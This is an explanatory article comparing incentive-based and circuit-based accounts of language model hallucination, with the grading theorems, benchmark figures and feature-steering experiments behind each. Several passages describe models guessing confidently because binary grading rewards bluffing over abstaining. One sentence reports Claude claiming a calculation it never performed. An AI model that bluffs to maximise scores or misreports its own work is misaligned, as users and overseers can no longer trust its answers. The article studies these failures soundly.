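# Incentive-based and circuit-based explanations of language model hallucination

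## What has to be explained when a language model hallucinates?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models, and they sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts. Researchers call this hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example. On 11 May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, telling it to respond with a day and month "if you know". In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

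The three dates also differ from one another. A model that had picked up one wrong date from a faulty web page would probably repeat it, so three different dates look like guesses. The problem is not confined to one model. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* article that grew out of the earlier preprint, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. The answers were a statistical bandwidth, an investment fund and a group-buying scheme, all of which were wrong.

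A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. "Plausible" excludes gibberish, and "presents as fact" excludes the invented birthdays in a short story. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, also count text that the available information does not support. If DeepSeek-V3 had guessed the right date, its statement would have been true but unsupported, and so a hallucination only by the second definition, although the model might have arrived at it in the same way as it arrived at 15 June.

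Instead of hallucinating, the model could have abstained, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. It is not always clear which responses count as abstentions. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, includes partial cases, where a model says that it can't answer but then guesses anyway. It also includes refusals of harmful requests, which are a separate matter from not knowing the answer. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models abstain when they should, a second language model judges the responses and is instructed to accept an expression of high uncertainty as an abstention. The same hedged guess can therefore count as an abstention in one study and an error in another.

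### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Given the start of a sentence about somebody's birthday, it tends to supply a date, because a date usually comes next in the corpus. In the second stage, post-training, developers use examples, preferences or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. A reward is a number that the training procedure assigns to a response, and the procedure adjusts the model to make responses with high rewards more likely.

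*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows what the second stage changes. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with a name about which it seems to have no information, Michael Batkin. They first removed the usual chat formatting, so that the model operated like a base model, and it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When they asked it in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

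Developers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. SimpleQA, for instance, contains 4,326 short factual questions. Most popular benchmarks use binary grading, which gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention.

Rewards and benchmark scores work differently. A reward changes the model during training, whereas a benchmark score used only for testing influences which data, methods and finished model the developer keeps, without changing the model itself. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the preprint, acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The word "incentive" therefore covers both training and selection. Either could favor guessing, but evidence that one does isn't necessarily evidence that the other does.

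Calibration is agreement between the probability a model gives its answers and how often they are right. A weather forecaster, for example, is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for her other forecasts. Calibration requires very little information, and it doesn't by itself make a model answer "I don't know". If a model has no information about Kalai's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, it is as well calibrated as it could be. But if it then picks one of those dates and prints it, it will hallucinate a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

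### Features, circuits and interventions

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next piece of text. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's internal activity that tends to stand for a recognisable concept. Researchers find candidate features with automated methods, then label each one after looking at the texts that activate it. A circuit is a set of features and the causal connections between them that together produce a behaviour.

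In a simple case from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". Their analysis suggested that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for the idea of a capital to produce "Austin". But a feature can be active during a computation without contributing to the result, so the researchers tested the Texas features by suppressing them and activating features for California in their place. The model's answer changed to "Sacramento".

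Researchers call this sort of experiment an intervention. The most common form is steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activity by hand to see how the output changes. Without an intervention, a claim about a circuit would rest on correlation. Interventions still leave room for doubt, because a large enough change to a model's internal numbers can produce effects that never occur in ordinary use.

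### Lacking an answer and answering anyway

In the birthday example, DeepSeek-V3 apparently lacked the right date but gave a date anyway. Both facts need explaining. The missing date is hardly surprising, since no corpus records everybody's birthday. It is puzzling that the model still gave one, especially as the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it.

Ignorance alone does not produce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that lacks almost all knowledge but never hallucinates. It answers what it can using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI makes a similar point with a small model that has learned no Māori. That model can respond "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

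Measurements on real models pull the two facts apart as well. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two models gave right answers about equally often, but o4-mini made nearly three times as many errors. A difference in knowledge can't account for a gap that large. The figures may even overstate o4-mini's knowledge, since some of its right answers could be lucky guesses. The models differ mainly in what they do when they have no good answer.

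A model that answers wrongly may still know the right answer. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three mid-sized models each trivia question six times, and credited a model with knowing the answer only if it answered correctly all six times. They then tested the models with altered prompts. The mildest version added an instruction to be factual and precise, along with one worked example, and the models still got between 4% and 12% of the known questions wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, which had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, now named the Arctic fox. When the researchers put three questions with false answers before the question, the error rate on known questions reached 24% in the worst case.

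These errors also respond to a different remedy. Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to answer factually regardless of any problems in the text. Depending on the model and the setting, this corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on questions the models knew. On questions where a model had never produced the right answer, the success rate stayed at about 3% or below. This is roughly what one should expect, since an instruction can't retrieve a fact the model doesn't have. When a fact is missing, the useful options are to look it up or to abstain.

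*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that, at least for one kind of question, models have some internal sign that the answer is missing. The researchers took ten models of modest size and, before each had produced any text, compared how strongly it favoured the most likely opening of an answer over the most likely opening of an abstention. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, this score ranked the pair correctly about 81% of the time on average, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a failure of control rather than of knowledge, meaning that the model has some internal sign of trouble and answers regardless.

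That conclusion may not hold for all hallucinations. Their unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or came with a passage that didn't contain the answer. Kalai's birthday has a definite answer that the model lacks, and a model might be worse at detecting that kind of gap. An 81% success rate also means the internal signal is misleading on many questions. Some hallucinations may come from a weak signal, and others from a good signal that has too little influence on the output.

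### The incentive account and the circuit account

According to the incentive account, models hallucinate because training and evaluation reward guessing over abstention. Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI proposed this account with Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology. They argue that pretraining, even on an error-free corpus, leads a base model to state falsehoods about facts that the corpus barely covers, and that binary grading then favours models that guess over those that abstain.

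Researchers who take the circuit-based approach look for the cause of hallucination in the model's internal activity. Ferrando and colleagues reported features that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names, and Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic later traced a circuit around such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In this circuit, a "can't answer" feature makes the assistant more likely to decline, while a known-entity feature, active when the model processes a name it has learned facts about, suppresses the "can't answer" feature. A hallucination occurs when a familiar name causes this suppression but the model lacks the particular fact it needs.

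Both accounts fit the birthday example. Kalai has published a good deal, so his name probably occurs far more often in a training corpus than his date of birth does. On the incentive account, a base model gets such sparsely recorded facts wrong, and an assistant developed under binary grading keeps guessing because a wrong date scores no worse than "I don't know". On the circuit account, the familiar name suppresses the "I don't know" response that would have been appropriate. The circuit explanation is an extrapolation, since the experiments behind it used Gemma, Llama and Claude models rather than DeepSeek-V3.

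The accounts overlap most clearly on factual questions that a model answers from memory, without a search engine or document. Other errors are also called hallucinations. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* separates factuality hallucinations, which contradict facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions or from a text the user supplied. When a model misreports a document it has just received, the fact was available, and the mistake may have nothing to do with how familiar a name is to the model.

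Long reasoning adds other possible causes of hallucination. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no trace of the calculation inside the model. Short questions can also produce errors with distinct causes. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Kalai and colleagues attribute this largely to the way such models represent text in chunks of several letters, which makes it hard to count single letters. They intend their statistical analysis to cover such errors, as well as models with search and reasoning. The evidence for the circuit account is narrower and comes mostly from questions about named people, places and works.

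The researchers who proposed the incentive-based and circuit-based explanations do not treat them as rivals. Lindsey and colleagues write that hallucination "is rooted in the pre-training objective", which is close to half of the incentive account, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that a model's internal activity carries signals about its accuracy. Still, both accounts seem to answer the same question, why language models hallucinate, and they answer it differently. The incentive account focuses on how answers are scored, and the circuit account on the link between recognising a name and answering. Perhaps there is more than one question here, since someone who asks why DeepSeek-V3 said 15 June may want to know why it didn't give the right date, or why it didn't say "I don't know". If so, the two accounts may not compete, and each may explain something that the other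 leaves open.

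## How could training and grading make a model guess?

The incentive account combines a theorem about pretraining with an argument about grading. Kalai and colleagues presented it in a preprint in September 2025 and again in *Nature* in April 2026. The mathematics hardly changed. The *Nature* supplement renumbers the theorems but proves the result about rare facts with the same constants. The new title is about evaluating models for accuracy, a narrower subject than the old title's, which was about explaining hallucination in general. The article also adds experiments. In the accompanying notebook, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, four leading models answer all the SimpleQA questions under different instructions about abstaining. The tests proposed in the preprint as "explicit confidence targets" became "open-rubric" evaluations in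 the article.

### Using a language model as a classifier

Pretraining aims to give each piece of text roughly the probability it has in the distribution that the corpus samples, which statisticians call density estimation. The theorem is that models that do this well must make errors. Some models that do it badly make none, such as one that responds "I don't know" to everything or one that recites random documents from an error-free corpus.

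The proof compares generating statements with judging them. The judging task, which Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem, is to sort plausible statements into valid ones and errors. In the preprint's illustration, "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" is valid and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" is an error. Half of the test examples come from the training distribution, which the researchers assume is free of errors, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. "I don't know" counts as valid.

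A language model can serve as the classifier without separate training because it already assigns a probability to every response. It classifies a response as valid if that probability is above a threshold of one divided by the number of possible errors. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and a model that gives 15 June a probability of 10% classifies that date as valid. If prompts differ in their number of possible errors, the threshold uses the smallest number.

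The theorem then relates two error rates:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

- err is the probability that the base model's response is an error, averaged over the prompts it receives.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that the threshold classifier gets wrong.
- V_c is the set of valid responses to a prompt c, and E_c is the set of plausible but erroneous ones. The bars count members, so the fraction divides the largest number of valid responses to any prompt by the smallest number of errors.
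- δ compares two totals for the responses above the threshold: the probability the model gives them and the probability the training distribution gives them. It is the size of the difference.

Suppose a model has no information about anyone's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the right date is the only valid response. Since 1/365 is just below the threshold, the classifier rejects every date. It therefore misclassifies all the valid examples and none of the errors, so err_iiv is 1/2. No response is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's real error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%, so the bound is nearly exact in this case.

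The general proof treats responses above and below the threshold separately. The model gives each error above the threshold a probability of more than one over the number of errors, while the Is-It-Valid test gives it at most half as much weight. Each such mistake therefore counts at least twice as much in generation as in classification.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are true statements to which the model gives very little probability. The training distribution gives these statements some total probability, say 20%. If δ is small, the model must also put about 20% on the responses below the threshold. But few of those responses are valid, and none can receive more than the threshold, so almost all of the 20% has to go to errors. A well-fitted model therefore sets aside the right total probability for facts it hasn't learned, but most of it goes to false statements that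 look like those facts.

The counterexamples are consistent with the bound because their δ is large. Suppose that in the training distribution 90% of birthday questions get the right date and 10% get "I don't know". A model that always abstains puts all its probability on a response that should have 10%, so δ is 0.9. The classifier rejects every date, err_iiv is 0.45, and the bound falls just below zero, which is consistent with a model that makes no errors. The model that recites its corpus also has a large δ, because it gives no probability to true statements that the corpus leaves out.

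δ should be small after pretraining because if it isn't zero, a small adjustment to the model would still lower the loss. The usual pretraining loss, cross-entropy, is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the model's probability for the text x. Let A be the set of responses above the threshold, and suppose the model gives A too much total probability. Multiplying the probability of everything in A by a number s slightly below 1, and then rescaling so that the total is 1 again, would lower the loss. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s is p̂(A) − p(A), where p is the training distribution, and the size of that slope is exactly δ.

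This argument is good but not a guarantee, since it assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training comes close to a point where no small change helps. A small δ is also a weak condition, since even the uninformed model in the birthday example has a δ of zero. As evidence, Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4, which show that the base model was well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning was less so. Those plots cover multiple-choice questions with four options, so they are only indirect evidence about the free text that the theorem covers.

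### Facts that occur only once

The bound matters only if err_iiv is large, and for many kinds of statement it isn't. Spelling, for example, follows patterns, and large models rarely misspell words. In OpenAI's summary of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues use the example of pet photos. An algorithm can learn to sort them into cats and dogs, but if the labels are the pets' birthdays, no algorithm will do well on new photos.

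Misclassification has causes other than absent patterns. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, can't tell whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" that determines the pronoun came earlier. On an even mix of the two sentences, it errs at least half the time, however much text it trains on. Even a perfect learner would fail to decrypt a securely encrypted message without the key. The theorem covers all of these cases, but only its result for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, leads to a figure that one could in principle obtain from the corpus.

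For these facts, Kalai and colleagues use a simplified world in which each question has one right answer, chosen at random from a fixed set of possible answers and independently of the answers to other questions. The training data consist of N examples, each pairing a question with either its right answer or "I don't know". A question is a singleton if exactly one example answers it, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. Suppose ten examples state Einstein's birthday six times, a second person's twice, and two other people's once each. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, even though two of the four questions are singletons.

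Counting singletons, the examples that appear exactly once, comes from a method of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953. The method uses the share of singletons in a corpus to estimate how much the corpus has missed, measured as the probability that the next example will be new. This works because an example removed at random from the corpus would be new to the rest if and only if it was a singleton.

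About the facts it has missed, training can provide no information. The proof exploits this by imagining that chance picks the right answers to unseen questions only after training is over. Whatever the threshold classifier does with those answers, it will be wrong half the time on average, and the factor of 2 in the theorem turns that half into a whole. The result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

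err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N in it allows for bad luck in sampling. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and 364 wrong dates per question, the size of the corpus makes a great difference:

| Training examples (N) | Allowance for sampling | Lower bound on err |
|---|---|---|
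| 100 million | 0.015 | about 0.18 − δ |
| 1 million | 0.118 | about 0.08 − δ |
| 100,000 | 0.329 | below zero |

In the preprint's introduction, Kalai and colleagues say more simply that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, we should expect errors on at least 20% of birthday facts. That is a fair summary when the corpus is very large and δ is small, but with 100,000 examples the theorem doesn't rule out any error rate. The figures also count errors across all birthday questions, weighted by how often people ask them, so an error rate of 18% doesn't mean that the model is wrong about 18% of people.

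Kalai and colleagues also give an upper bound. They describe a simple procedure that produces a perfectly calibrated model, and its error rate is at most about 0.20 in the case with 100 million examples. For facts of this kind, the singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

The procedure memorises every answer in the training data, including the singletons, and guesses only where the data contain no answer. So the theorem does not imply that a model will get once-stated facts wrong, although real models may well do so. The memorising model also answers "I don't know" to each question exactly as often as the training distribution does, whether or not it has memorised the answer. If people writing about Kalai's birthday say they don't know it 10% of the time, the model will also output "I don't know" 10% of the time, even if it has memorised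 the date.

Real facts are less arbitrary than the ones in this simplified world. A surname is some evidence of nationality, and a graduation year is good evidence of a birth year, so a model can often do better than chance on a fact it has never seen. Other simplifications make the bound underestimate how often models err, because real corpora contain falsehoods and the same fact can be worded in many ways.

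### A test of the singleton claim

The theorem grew out of a similar bound that Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) for a model that produces statements without prompts and cannot abstain. They called facts that appear once "monofacts". Miao and Kearns tested this earlier bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025).

Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year) and had it generate 10,000 more. They varied the monofact rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often facts repeated in the training data. As the rate rose, the share of generated facts that were false rose roughly linearly, from about 0% to about 50%.

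The figure of 50% rather than 100% need not contradict the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the monofact rate in these models. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide and didn't check it strictly. When they treated it as an equation, the coefficients varied a good deal with the type of model and data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites their simulations as confirming the prediction, and notes that one could estimate hallucination rates from simple statistics of the training data if a model is well calibrated enough. Any such estimate would probably be rough, given how much the coefficients varied.

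In a second set of experiments, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small transformer models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on biographies of invented people. Again, data with fewer monofacts led to fewer hallucinations. They then tried to lower the hallucination rate by making the models less calibrated. To do this, they repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training. In the smallest T5 model, hallucinations fell by roughly 40% while miscalibration rose, a tradeoff the bound permits.

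In GPT-2, by contrast, late repetition increased hallucinations, and only repetition at the start of training reduced them, by 8% to 10%. This is a reason for caution about the headline figure, since GPT-2 is built more like today's chatbots than T5 is. The result is still consistent with the theorem, which implies that a model can't have both few hallucinations and good calibration when the monofact rate is high. The theorem doesn't imply that making a model less calibrated always reduces hallucination, and a model could easily become both less calibrated and less accurate.

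The experiments are good evidence that the rarity of facts affects how often small models make things up, and that the bound is tight enough to be relevant. They provide no evidence about abstention, because the design followed the earlier theorem. The study is also not fully independent of the theory. The published version of February 2026 lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, and these initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala.

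### Why abstaining never scores best

Based on the account so far, post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise guess. The second part is meant to explain why this hasn't happened, and it begins with a short proof.

Under binary grading, a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. A response's expected score is therefore its probability of being correct. There are finitely many possible responses and at least one must be correct, so their probabilities of being correct add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities is above zero. Giving that response has a higher expected score than abstaining, so abstaining is never the best choice, however uncertain the test-taker is. For Kalai's birthday, a blind guess has an expected score of 1/365, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

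Kalai and colleagues call the proof trivial. It applies equally to models with a search engine, since guessing still beats abstaining when the search finds nothing. The proof assumes that the grader would accept some answer, but on a few tests the correct response is that nobody can tell. In one question from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, two people flee the scene of a bombing and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb. The text gives no clue, so a model earns the point by saying that the answer can't be determined.

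For the preprint, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in June 2025 and found that nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". Eight of the ten came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions.

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model scores responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" might therefore score lower than a fabrication that looks helpful. This is an inference from the instructions, and Kalai and colleagues did not measure how graders score such responses. They also mention that graders of this kind sometimes accept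 wrong answers, especially long ones, to mathematical problems, which would make bluffing more attractive.

The ten benchmarks were chosen for their influence, so they aren't a representative sample, and the wider HELM collection includes tests that allow "I don't know". But influential benchmarks are the right ones to examine in an argument about what developers care about.

The ranking of the two OpenAI models compared earlier on SimpleQA depends on the scoring rule. Per hundred questions, o4-mini gives 24 right answers and 75 wrong ones, while gpt-5-thinking-mini gives 22 right and 26 wrong. Binary grading deducts nothing for wrong answers, so o4-mini ranks higher, by 24 points to 22. If each wrong answer deducted a twentieth of a point, gpt-5-thinking-mini would lead by 20.7 to 20.25. With a one-point penalty, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

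### Confidence targets and open rubrics

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose basing the penalty on a confidence target t, the level of confidence above which an answer is worth giving. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

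The penalty follows from the target. If a model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is

q − (1 − q)·t/(1 − t)

This is positive when q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q > t. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer when its confidence is above t and abstain when it is below. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The preprint mistakenly gives 2 for t = 0.75, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to t = 2/3.) Setting t to 0 removes the penalty and restores binary grading.

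Kalai and colleagues add that the question should include the scoring rule. An evaluation is open-rubric if the prompt specifies how the grader will score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. When the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a cautious model wins if it is high and a bold one wins if it is low, so the ranking partly reflects which model's level of caution happens to suit the penalty. When the penalty is stated, a single model can be the best at every penalty level by changing how readily it abstains.

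Evaluators can also ask the same questions with different confidence targets and check whether the model's accuracy and error rate change as they should. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. The model has to answer only when its confidence meets the target, without stating a probability, which avoids awkward sentences such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th".

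An open rubric can encourage guessing. *SimpleQA Verified*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI about Google's cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, describes a prompt that Epoch adds to each question: "This is a guessing game, not a test. There's no penalty for being wrong". This in effect states a target of t = 0. Epoch describes it as an anti-abstention prompt, and presumably wouldn't have written it if models always guessed when abstaining earned nothing. Some models evidently abstain even on a test where the best strategy is to guess.

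Kalai and colleagues want open rubrics in the main benchmarks, including SWE-bench, as well as in specialised tests of hallucination. They contrast hallucination with the habit of beginning too many responses with "Certainly", which one dedicated test can fix because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. Abstaining does lower scores on most other tests, so a model that improves on a hallucination benchmark may do worse on nearly all the others.

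The preprint acknowledges that the scheme has limits. The scheme treats all wrong answers to a question as equally bad, and it makes little allowance for hedged answers. In Kalai's case, "sometime in autumn" would be true and more useful than a wrong date or no answer.

### Three routes from scoring to guessing

The fact that binary grading favours guessing doesn't by itself show that it makes models guess. "Incentive" can refer to the pretraining loss, the reward in post-training, or developers' choice among finished models, and these don't all work like an exam.

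The pretraining loss depends on the probabilities that the model gives to text that people wrote, not on grades for its answers. A model that can't predict which date comes next gets the lowest expected loss by spreading its probability evenly over the possible dates, and a falsehood appears only when someone samples one of them. "I don't know" does badly under this loss because people rarely write it where a date would normally go, which is not the reason it does badly in an exam. In an interview for IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, Vempala said that training could penalise "I don't know" less than other wrong predictions, but that this might have other undesirable consequences.

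A reward in post-training works much more like an exam. Suppose a model assigns one date a 60% chance of being right and another 40%, and the reward is 1 for the right date and 0 for anything else. If it picks dates in proportion to those probabilities, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. If it always gives the likelier date, the average is 0.6. Answering "I don't know" earns 0. The reward therefore pushes the model to always give the likelier date, so its output no longer reflects its uncertainty. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, similarly describes reinforcement learning as giving out a cookie for each right answer.

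But developers can and do reward other things. The preprint lists several post-training methods that have reduced hallucinations, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a December 2025 talk presenting the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala agreed that post-training lowers the hallucination rate while damaging calibration. So the claim must be that assistants hallucinate less than base models but more than they would if their rewards gave some credit for abstaining. A survey of public benchmarks can't establish this because it doesn't cover the rewards used in training. Establishing it requires experiments that change the reward and keep the rest of the training fixed.

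If developers choose among models by leaderboard score, and models that guess more score higher, guessing will become more common even if developers aren't selecting for it. The preprint's evidence is that developers advertise their results on these benchmarks. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results on most of the same tests. This shows that developers pay attention to the scores, but not that a more cautious model has ever been passed over because of them.

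Leaderboards may well push developers towards models that guess, but a developer can evidently resist this pressure. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA. As Kalai and colleagues point out, the company's published guidelines for model behaviour also rank expressing uncertainty above making a confident error.

### Inevitable for base models, with no mechanism named

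Kalai and colleagues claim that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and disagree with researchers who have concluded that language models will always hallucinate. Their theorem is narrower still, because it applies only when δ is small and the model can't work out the facts from its corpus. It implies that a model that never errs on such facts must have a large δ, so that it no longer matches the distribution of its training text. This would be a failure in a base model, but it may be what the developer of an assistant wants, since users don't need the assistant to produce birthdays as often as the web does. Vempala said in his talk that there was no reason in principle why post-training couldn't bring hallucinations down to zero.

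The theorem treats a model as a probability distribution over responses, regardless of how the model computes that distribution. It applies equally to a table of word pairs, a transformer (the type of neural network behind current chatbots) and any future design, whether or not the model predicts one word at a time. Because the theorem is this general, it doesn't support the separate claim that hallucination is built into transformers, and it can't be used to identify the part of a network that produced a wrong date.

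The argument about grading has the same gap. The rule "answer only if your confidence exceeds t" assumes that the model has a confidence it can act on. An outside observer can tell that the model is guessing when it spreads probability evenly over dates, but the network may still have no internal signal of this uncertainty that could trigger an "I don't know". An incentive to abstain would have to create such a signal or connect an existing one to the response, and the statistical analysis is compatible with either.

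## What happens inside a model when it answers or declines?

Ferrando and colleagues looked for an internal signal of this kind in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They focused on names, such as film titles. A model that doesn't recognise a film's title is unlikely to recall its director, so the model's internal activity as it processes the title might already indicate whether it can recall anything about the film.

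### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and every layer adds to the values in that list. Individual numbers are hard to interpret, probably because the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers. Ferrando and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express each list as a combination of a few features. Theirs came from Gemma Scope, a published collection that covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models.

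An autoencoder turns a list x into a much longer list of activations, a(x), most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from them. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·‖a(x)‖₀

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, ‖a(x)‖₀ is the number of nonzero activations, and λ is the penalty for each one. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features at once. Each feature has a direction d, which it contributes to x̂ when active. Steering with the feature means replacing x with x + αd, where α sets the strength.

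The researchers gathered 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, an open database. They had the models complete sentences about each one's attributes, such as a player's birthplace or a song's album. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels are rough, as they acknowledge, because a model can guess an attribute correctly or be able to recall facts that the test left out. The threshold for "known" is also low, so a film could qualify if the model gave its director and release date but could not name its cast.

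Each feature's score for a type of name was the share of known names on which it was active, at the last token of the name, minus the same share for unknown names. Ranking features by their lowest score across the four types favored those that work for all kinds of names. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, the top known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". The top unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a nonexistent Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

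Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features merely track predictability, since the end of a famous title is easier to predict than the end of an obscure one. They compared the features' activity on a large sample of web text with the probability the model gave each token. The correlation was below 0.07 for both features in both Gemma models and in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model on which they repeated much of the study.

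They also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Model | Unknown-entity feature active | Known-entity feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |

The differences are in the expected direction, but the unknown-entity feature misses nearly half of the songs in the Gemma models. Some of the missed titles may match older songs or common phrases.

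### Steering Gemma into abstaining

Ferrando and colleagues then put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma, which Google had trained to abstain on some questions. They identified abstentions by searching for stock phrases, such as a claim to lack access to the information. The smaller model abstained on some of the questions without steering. When the researchers added the unknown-entity direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn, the model abstained on almost all of them, for every type of entity. The same steering made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

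Steering the opposite way, by adding the known-entity direction, had less effect and made abstentions only slightly rarer. But in one clear example of induced hallucination, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, then invented an answer after the researchers raised the known-entity feature.

In another experiment, the researchers edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, and the model abstained much less often. This complements the steering because it removes a signal the model already produces instead of adding one from outside. The edit is crude, though, because it changes every layer at once.

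The steering was very strong, with the added direction about twice as large as everything else in the token's list at that layer. The results can be erratic. For example, without steering, the smaller model answered that Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player it has no facts about, was born in Berlin. With α at 200, it responded that it had no access to such details, and at 400 that it couldn't find any information about him. At 500, which is within the range used in the main experiment, it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 600 it declined again. At 1,200, the response opened with a fragment of a word.

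The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects. In Llama, raising the known-entity feature didn't reduce abstentions. So only the unknown-entity feature had a consistent effect on whether a model abstains.

### From recognising a name to recalling facts

The features also influence how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma, the early layers gather the parts of a name into its last token. Later, attention heads, which copy information between tokens, move attributes from that token to the end of the sentence, where the model has to produce the answer. Two such heads in the smaller model are head 5 of layer 18 (L18H5) and head 3 of layer 20 (L20H3). For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, L18H5 promotes words like "Clippers" and "Raptors", and L20H3 promotes "NBA" and "basketball".

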